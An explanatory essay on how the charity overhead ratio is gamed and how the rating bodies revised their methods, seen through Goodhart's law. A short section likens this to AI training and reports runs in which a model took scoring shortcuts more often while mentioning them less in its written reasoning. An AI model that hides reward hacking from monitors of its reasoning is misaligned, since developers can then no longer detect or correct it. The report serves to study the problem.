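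All the defendants settled, so the charges never went to trial. According to the FTC, the settlements dissolved Cancer Fund of America and a sister charity and banned their president, James Reynolds Sr., from profiting from charity fundraising. They also imposed a $75.8 million judgment, but suspended it for Reynolds once he surrendered certain assets. The other two charities had already agreed to dissolve.

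Honest accounts would have deterred donors. As a rough illustration, a charity that spends 85 percent of $187 million on fundraising has an overhead ratio of at least 85 percent. If it also counts $223 million of goods as program spending, the same fundraising is only 39 percent of total spending.

In other disputes over donated goods, the charities defend their methods. In 2018 California's attorney general issued an order against Food for the Poor, which had valued donated drugs at US market prices. The drug companies had barred the drugs' use in the United States, and international prices were far lower. According to America (2018), the charity told Catholic News Service that it had done nothing wrong and had appealed.

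### Four ways for a proxy to fail

*Categorizing Variants of Goodhart's Law* (Manheim and Garrabrant, 2018) distinguishes four ways that optimizing for a proxy can break its statistical relationship with the goal. The paper does not discuss charities, but overhead offers an example of each.

Regressional effects occur because an imperfect proxy mixes the goal with noise, which is just a random error in the simplest model. The top scorers tend to have lucky errors, so their true quality is lower than their scores suggest. *Embedded Agency* (2019) gives the example of choosing basketball players by height alone. Similarly, a donor who picks the lowest overhead ratio among a thousand charities is partly selecting for charities with expensive drugs and favorable guesses about staff time. This happens even if nobody responds to the donor's choice.

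An extremal effect occurs when a relationship that holds over the ordinary range fails at extreme values. Cutting a charity's overhead ratio from 70 to 30 percent may well remove waste, but going from 10 to 2 percent may mean losing the bookkeeper and the student database.

Causal effects occur when someone changes a proxy without improving the goal it stands for. Lecy and Searing found that reported overhead declines with size among charities with revenue above about $550,000, and larger organizations can spread their fixed costs more widely. If larger charities also get better results, low overhead would go together with good results because both come with size. A government that capped a small charity's overhead would lower the charity's ratio without giving it the advantages of size.

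Adversarial effects come from people with goals of their own. The operators of Cancer Fund of America wanted donors' money and knew that donors looked at overhead, so they produced a better overhead figure. Manheim and Garrabrant also count "cobra effects" as adversarial. In these, a reward gives people a reason to distort the measure. The name comes from a story, possibly untrue, that British officials in India paid for dead cobras and people bred cobras to collect the money. A food bank that neglects its roof to keep a grant is responding to such a reward. If it cuts spending so deeply that its work suffers, this is also an extremal effect, so one case can belong to several types.

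*Some Comments on “Goodhart Taxonomy”*, which discusses an earlier version of the list, objects that the regressional type does not seem to be what the original law was about. Goodhart's monetary example started with a steady relationship, but the overhead ratio probably never had a steady relationship with impact. Lecy and Searing saw no meaningful body of evidence that lower overhead leads to greater impact, and the more efficient of the Habitat for Humanity affiliates tended to have higher overhead.

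Those findings come from a period when donors already cared about the overhead ratio, so they don't rule out that the ratio once worked better. But the £1 drug raises a program's ratio even when donors apply no pressure and charities report accurately, so the ratio was probably a poor proxy for impact from the start. It was a better proxy for gross waste, and Goodhart's law applies more fully to that use, because charities with something to hide learned to fake a low ratio.

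### A parallel in AI training

Manheim and Garrabrant wrote partly with AI in mind, because Goodhart effects matter more when the optimizer is more powerful. *The Problem with Metrics is a Fundamental Problem for AI* (2020) uses real-world cases of Goodhart's law to examine the harm AI can do by overemphasizing metrics. Researchers call it specification gaming when an AI system scores well on its stated objective without doing what its designers wanted.

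A recent example from Google resembles the reclassification of costs, though the comparison is only an analogy. Many AI models write out their reasoning before they answer, and developers can check it for signs that a model is taking a shortcut to a high score. *Developing Gemini 4 Argon responsibly and safely* (Dragan and Popa, 2026) describes a training run in which a penalty for shortcuts was accidentally applied to this reasoning. Open discussion of shortcuts fell by 61 percent, while the share of shortcuts that the model took without mentioning them rose from 11.2 to 36.4 percent.

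Cheng (2026), in *Vincent Cheng's Shortform*, also quotes Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026) on a small training run that was not part of any production model. During training, signs of shortcuts in the model's solutions became 26 percent more common, even as the model wrote about them less. Similarly, charities that move salaries into the program column report less overhead but still pay those salaries.

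Google has better evidence of what caused the change than Lecy and Searing had for charities, because mentions of shortcuts stayed roughly constant in a comparable run that did not penalize the model's written reasoning.

Charities also have missions, which limit how much they will sacrifice for a better rating. The staff of a literacy agency, for example, want adults to learn to read whatever the agency's overhead ratio. A rating gives charities a reason to act differently, while training changes an AI model itself, making whatever earned a high score more likely next time. Neither process requires an intention to deceive, as the charities with poor bookkeeping show.

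A charity's accounts are also easier to check than reasoning that an AI model does not write down. An auditor can compare the charity's tax return with its invoices, payroll and whatever time records it keeps. Unwritten reasoning leaves no such records, although developers can still examine the model's solutions for signs of shortcuts.

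## The 2013 letter and what the rating bodies changed

The organizations that published overhead figures warned donors about them several years before the 2013 letter. A December 2009 press release, which appears in eJewishPhilanthropy's *The Worst (and Best) Way to Pick A Charity This Year*, included statements from two of their leaders. Bob Ottenhoff, the head of GuideStar, said that ratios could be extremely misleading. Ken Berger, the head of Charity Navigator, said that too many donors were paying too much attention to overhead.

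The release recommended GiveWell as one of three new sources of information, and GiveWell was pleased to see so much agreement. But GiveWell considered the ratio irrelevant to whether a charity changes lives, while Berger thought financial measures had a place and promised new ratings that would put more emphasis on effectiveness.

### The letter to donors

On June 17, 2013, the two organizations went further, together with BBB Wise Giving Alliance, which checks charities against 20 standards of conduct. Their chief executives, Art Taylor, Jacob Harold and Ken Berger, wrote to "the Donors of America" that overhead is "a poor measure of a charity's performance". They asked donors to consider transparency, governance, leadership and results instead. They also said many charities should spend more on overhead, including training, planning, evaluation and fundraising. Some of these costs keep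 a charity running, like a family's electric bill, and others improve it, like college tuition.

GuideStar (2013) invited charities to put the letter in their own appeals. Its announcement was milder than the letter. In it, GuideStar objected to using overhead as the "sole measure" of performance, so a donor could agree and still give the overhead ratio a lot of weight.

The research listed on the back of the letter gave good support to the claim that reported ratios are unreliable, with figures on charities that reported no fundraising or management costs. The list also included a 2001 survey in which more than half of American adults wanted overhead at 20 percent or less. Respondents ranked the overhead ratio and financial transparency above proven success in deciding whether to give.

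The evidence that more overhead would improve results was weaker. Taylor and his co-signatories cited a survey of nearly 2,000 nonprofit executives that linked unrestricted funding to less burnout. They also cited Fiennes's comparison of 11.5 with 10.8 percent, which was based on six recommended charities.

The 2013 letter's advice also made choosing a charity harder for donors. Transparency, governance and leadership describe how people run a charity, and a well-run charity with excellent accounts can still run a program that has no effect. Only results are direct evidence of impact, and in 2013 few charities had results that donors could look up.

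### Does an extreme ratio reveal fraud?

The signatories conceded that, at the extremes, the ratio can help to root out fraud and poor financial management. Karlan (2014) took the same view in *Here's how to determine if that charity is worth your dollars*, though by his figures such a check guards donors against a fairly rare mistake. The nearly 55,000 charities he analyzed received 94 percent of donations to American public charities. Only 2.5 percent of them, fewer than 1,400 organizations, had overhead above 50 percent, and they took in only 1 percent of the public's contributions.

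Karlan's count comes from the charities' own tax returns, so it misses charities that successfully hide their overhead. In the earlier illustration based on Cancer Fund of America, donated goods lowered the ratio to 39 percent, well under the 50 percent line. Karlan suggests that donors rule out charities using a stricter limit, perhaps 30 percent for administrative costs. That limit would exclude the charity in the illustration, but if donors applied it to all overhead, it would also exclude the Habitat for Humanity affiliate that spent 32 percent on overhead and produced 382 houses.

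The concession is reasonable if donors treat an extreme overhead ratio as a reason to ask questions. This check catches careless or brazen operators more easily than skilled ones, and a ratio that looks normal doesn't rule out problems at a charity.

### Objections from accountants

Five months after the letter, Brian Mittendorf, an accounting professor at Ohio State University, warned that the campaign could widen a rift between charities and donors. In The Chronicle of Philanthropy's *The Overhead Debate* (2013), he pointed out that newspapers had just reported embezzlement and other irregularities at more than 1,000 nonprofits. Wealthy donors had said in a survey that they did not give more mainly because they feared charities would not use the money wisely. Telling such people to look less closely at where their money went could sound tone deaf. He added that charities accused of misconduct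 were already citing the letter in their defense.

Mittendorf had no data on how donors reacted to the letter, but he was right to wonder whether readers had understood its more careful message. Taylor later recalled in BBB Wise Giving Alliance's *Wise Giving Wednesday* that more than one charity executive had wrongly assumed the Alliance no longer used expense ratios. If charity executives misread the letter, donors may well have too.

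Mittendorf wanted charities to publish more financial detail and have outsiders certify their internal controls. In October 2014, the signatories wrote a second letter, addressed to charities. According to BBB Wise Giving Alliance's *Charities Urged to Crush Overhead Myth* (2014), it asked them to share data on their performance, work out the true cost of achieving their mission, and stop featuring financial ratios in their appeals as a reason to trust them. Berger warned that the campaign would get no further unless charities focused more on results.

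An article in Nonprofit Quarterly defended accounting measures on different grounds. Auditors can verify them, donors can compare them across charities of any kind, and managers can control them. Measures of impact do worse on all three counts. It is hard to check how many people a literacy charity taught to read, and the charity may do well only because its students could nearly read when they arrived. If donors reward these results, charities have a reason to choose easy cases. The article mentions an accusation that a chain of cancer hospitals turned away patients who were less likely to be treatable.

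The point about verification is weaker than it looks, because an auditor can trace a salary to the payroll, but how it is divided among the columns of the tax return often rests on an estimate. Comparability doesn't help much if the comparison misleads, as it did among the Habitat for Humanity affiliates. The warning about easy cases is the most serious of these objections, because it applies to whatever measure of results replaces the ratio. The article itself recommended using impact measures alongside accounting measures.

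### A quarrel over what should replace the ratio

Late in 2013, Berger and Robert Penna, a consultant to Charity Navigator, attacked effective altruism in the Stanford Social Innovation Review. They considered comparisons between causes moralistic and elitist, though they had no objection to comparing the effectiveness of charities that work on the same cause.

MacAskill replied in Stanford Social Innovation Review with *What Charity Navigator Gets Wrong About Effective Altruism*. He had written to the two men to ask what they meant, and they largely accepted his summary of their view, which was that nobody can weigh one person's interests against another's, so helping one person never matters more than helping another. MacAskill responded with the example of a fire in which a rescuer can save either a family of five or a painting worth $20,000. Almost everyone would condemn a rescuer who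 chose the painting out of a passion for the arts. He saw no moral difference between that choice and giving $20,000 to a gallery when the same money could save several lives. Emergency room nurses also weigh people's interests when they treat a heart attack before a cold.

In the comments, Penna made the more modest claim that choosing a cause is a matter of individual conscience, and that nobody should tell donors their cause is unworthy. MacAskill replied that this works for choices that affect only the people making them, but that a donation to one cause leaves people elsewhere without help. He accepted that some comparisons are too hard to make, but did not think that was a reason to avoid the easy ones.

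MacAskill makes the better argument about the strong claim, which would rule out triage in hospitals as well as effective altruism. But his examples are easy cases, and a rating body also has to deal with hard ones. The overhead ratio had let raters avoid weighing causes against each other, since they could compute it for a charity in any cause. Anyone who replaces it with results must either compare charities only within a cause or decide how much an opera performance is worth relative to saving a life.

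### How Charity Navigator changed its ratings

Charity Navigator has mostly compared charities that do similar work. Its *Impact & Measurement* describes a score that compares a program's cost per outcome with that of similar programs and labels it reasonable, borderline or unreasonable. A literacy charity and a food bank can both score well, but a donor cannot use the scores to determine which does more good. Some charities also receive a cost-effectiveness rating, using a method that depends on the type of program.

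Charity Navigator has also relaxed its treatment of overhead. It used to expect charities to spend at least 85 percent of their budgets on programs. Under its current system, Encompass, it lowered that threshold to 70 percent because new evidence had shown that higher program spending does not always lead to more impact. The adult reading charity, at 78 percent, meets the new threshold but would have fallen short of the old one. In September 2023, Charity Navigator (2023) announced that it would stop scoring charities on the share of spending that goes to administration, the share that goes to fundraising, and growth in program spending.

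This change was smaller than it sounds. Charity Navigator still scores the program expense ratio, and a 70 percent threshold for programs is equivalent to a 30 percent threshold for overhead. But donors no longer see separate scores for administration and fundraising, and a charity can spend twice as large a share of its budget on overhead before it misses the threshold.

Most ratings still depend on finances and governance. Of the 242,627 charities Charity Navigator rated, 242,179 had a score for accountability and finance, but only 9,784, or 4 percent, had one for impact and measurement, according to its *CN Annual Report FY25* (2026). This gap can mislead donors who look only at the stars. After the 2023 wildfires in Hawaii, Charity Navigator promoted 26 four-star charities working on relief. According to The Chronicle of Philanthropy's *With 200,000 Nonprofits Rated, the New Charity Navigator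 Aims High, Falls Short* (2023), 16 of them had earned their stars on finance and accountability alone, and Charity Navigator had assessed only four for impact. One of the four, the American Red Cross, got a top impact score that was based on 2018 and 2019 data about its blood donation program and didn't cover disaster relief.

GuideStar, the third signatory, is now part of Candid, which does not rate the quality of charities' work. Jacob Harold, GuideStar's former chief executive, told the Chronicle that nobody has a fair way to measure the impact of both a Harvard and a Greenpeace. Since 2016, Candid has given its highest seal to charities that publish figures on their results, whatever the figures are. A charity can therefore earn the seal with poor results, but it also has less reason to exaggerate them.

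### Gaming the new impact scores

Charity Navigator commissioned Rethink Priorities' *Impact ranking database*, a study on ranking more than 230,000 charities by impact. The study assumes that building the database will take about one full-time employee and that maintaining it will take considerably less. With so little labor, much of the information has to come from the charities themselves.

In 2026, Charity Navigator added a reporting tool from True Impact, a company that measures social programs. According to Charity Navigator's *Spring 2026 Rating Methodology Update* (2026), a charity picks a template for its type of program and enters its outcomes. It labels the data behind each outcome a guess, an estimate or a direct measurement, and the last two count for much more in the score. It then enters the program's budget, including indirect costs, and the tool calculates the cost per outcome.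 Charity Navigator's team reviews the report and may suggest improvements before publication. The first 500 charities could join a pilot, and access for all rated charities was planned for later in the year. Charity Navigator's *The 2026 New Enhanced Encompass Rating System* (2026) schedules full integration for 2027.

The new score is closer than the overhead ratio to what donors should care about, but a charity can influence nearly every number in it. Suppose the adult reading charity reports that 500 adults learned to read in a year when it spent $1,000,000.

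| How the charity counts | Cost | Readers | Cost per reader |
|---|---|---|---|
| All costs, everyone who learned | $1,000,000 | 500 | $2,000 |
| Leaves out overhead | $780,000 | 500 | $1,560 |
| Also recruits adults who can nearly read | $780,000 | 650 | $1,200 |
| All costs, without the 100 who would have learned anyway | $1,000,000 | 400 | $2,500 |

The last row comes closest to the charity's impact, and it looks the worst. The second row breaks the tool's rules, but the charity fills in the budget itself. That row also reverses the old incentive, since a charity now gains by keeping the director's salary out of the program's budget instead of moving it in. The third row needs no false figure, because the charity did teach 650 people to read. This is the problem of easy cases that Nonprofit Quarterly described.

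A charity could also call a guess an estimate, report only its best program, or choose a template under which similar programs are expensive. Charity Navigator relies on charities' own reports for other parts of the impact and measurement score, which cover practices such as training staff in evaluation or sharing unfavorable findings.

These are predictions, since the tool is too new to have much of a record. Reviewers may catch some of the distortions, and they could compare program budgets with tax returns. The temptation to distort the figures will grow as more funders use them. The NonProfit Times' *Charity Navigator Updates Key Ratings System* describes a network through which a charity can send the same outcomes report to corporate giving programs. That saves paperwork, but it also lets one flattering report bring in money from several funders.

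Charity Navigator has tended to rate charities generously in the past. Laura Andes, its chief program officer, told the Chronicle in 2023 that she would rather credit a charity with impact by mistake than wrongly give it a negative report, because she believes most nonprofits have an impact. That protects good charities from unfairly low scores, but it makes a good score less informative.

### BBB Wise Giving Alliance keeps its limits

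BBB Wise Giving Alliance has changed its overhead rules the least. It still requires charities to spend at least 65 percent of total expenses on programs and no more than 35 percent of related contributions on fundraising, according to its *Wise Giving Guide* (2026). It planned to release a draft of revised standards in early 2026, according to its *BBB Charity Standards Revision Project*, but the spring and summer guide printed the existing limits.

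Unlike a ranking by overhead, these limits are pass or fail, and evaluators don't judge a charity's ratios any further. A charity that already spends 80 percent on programs gains nothing by cutting its bookkeeper to reach 90. The pressure is on charities near the limit, since one at 64 percent can pass by reclassifying one percentage point of its spending as program spending. A separate standard is meant to prevent this, and charities fail it if they understate their fundraising costs or overstate program spending. A charity that misses a limit can explain why its spending is reasonable, for example because it is new or because its cause carries a stigma.

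In the same guide, BBB Wise Giving Alliance tells donors to treat a promise that "100%" of donations will go to programs as a red flag. At worst the claim is false, and at best someone else is paying for the overhead, as private donors do at charity: water. The Alliance is therefore suspicious of both very low program spending and claims of no overhead. For charities between these extremes, it tells donors to look at effectiveness, transparency and accountability. This advice is close to the letter Taylor signed in 2013.

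### Overhead limits in public rules

Governments can enforce overhead limits with penalties beyond the loss of a seal. A 10 percent cap like those described earlier for South Korea and Austria would disqualify the adult reading charity, whose overhead is 22 percent, no matter how many people it taught. Losing the Austrian tax deduction also makes a charity more expensive for donors to support.

In August 2025, President Donald Trump signed an executive order on federal grants that moved the United States toward rewarding low overhead. Venable's *How the Latest Executive Order Reshapes Federal Grant Making and Oversight* (2025) quotes the order as saying that, "all else being equal", discretionary awards should favor institutions with lower indirect cost rates. An indirect cost rate compares the costs an institution cannot assign to a single project, such as buildings and accounting, with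 a base of direct costs. According to Greenberg Traurig's *Trump Administration Executive Order Requires Enhanced Oversight*, the order also directs the White House budget office to limit how much grant money can go to facilities and administration.

The preference makes sense if two applicants would achieve the same results with the same direct spending, because the one with lower indirect costs is cheaper. But officials can seldom predict results that precisely, while they can read the rates in the applications. They may therefore rely on the rates, just as the participants who saw only one charity relied on the figure that was easiest to judge. An applicant can also ask for less than its real indirect costs and make up the difference from other donations or by postponing building repairs.
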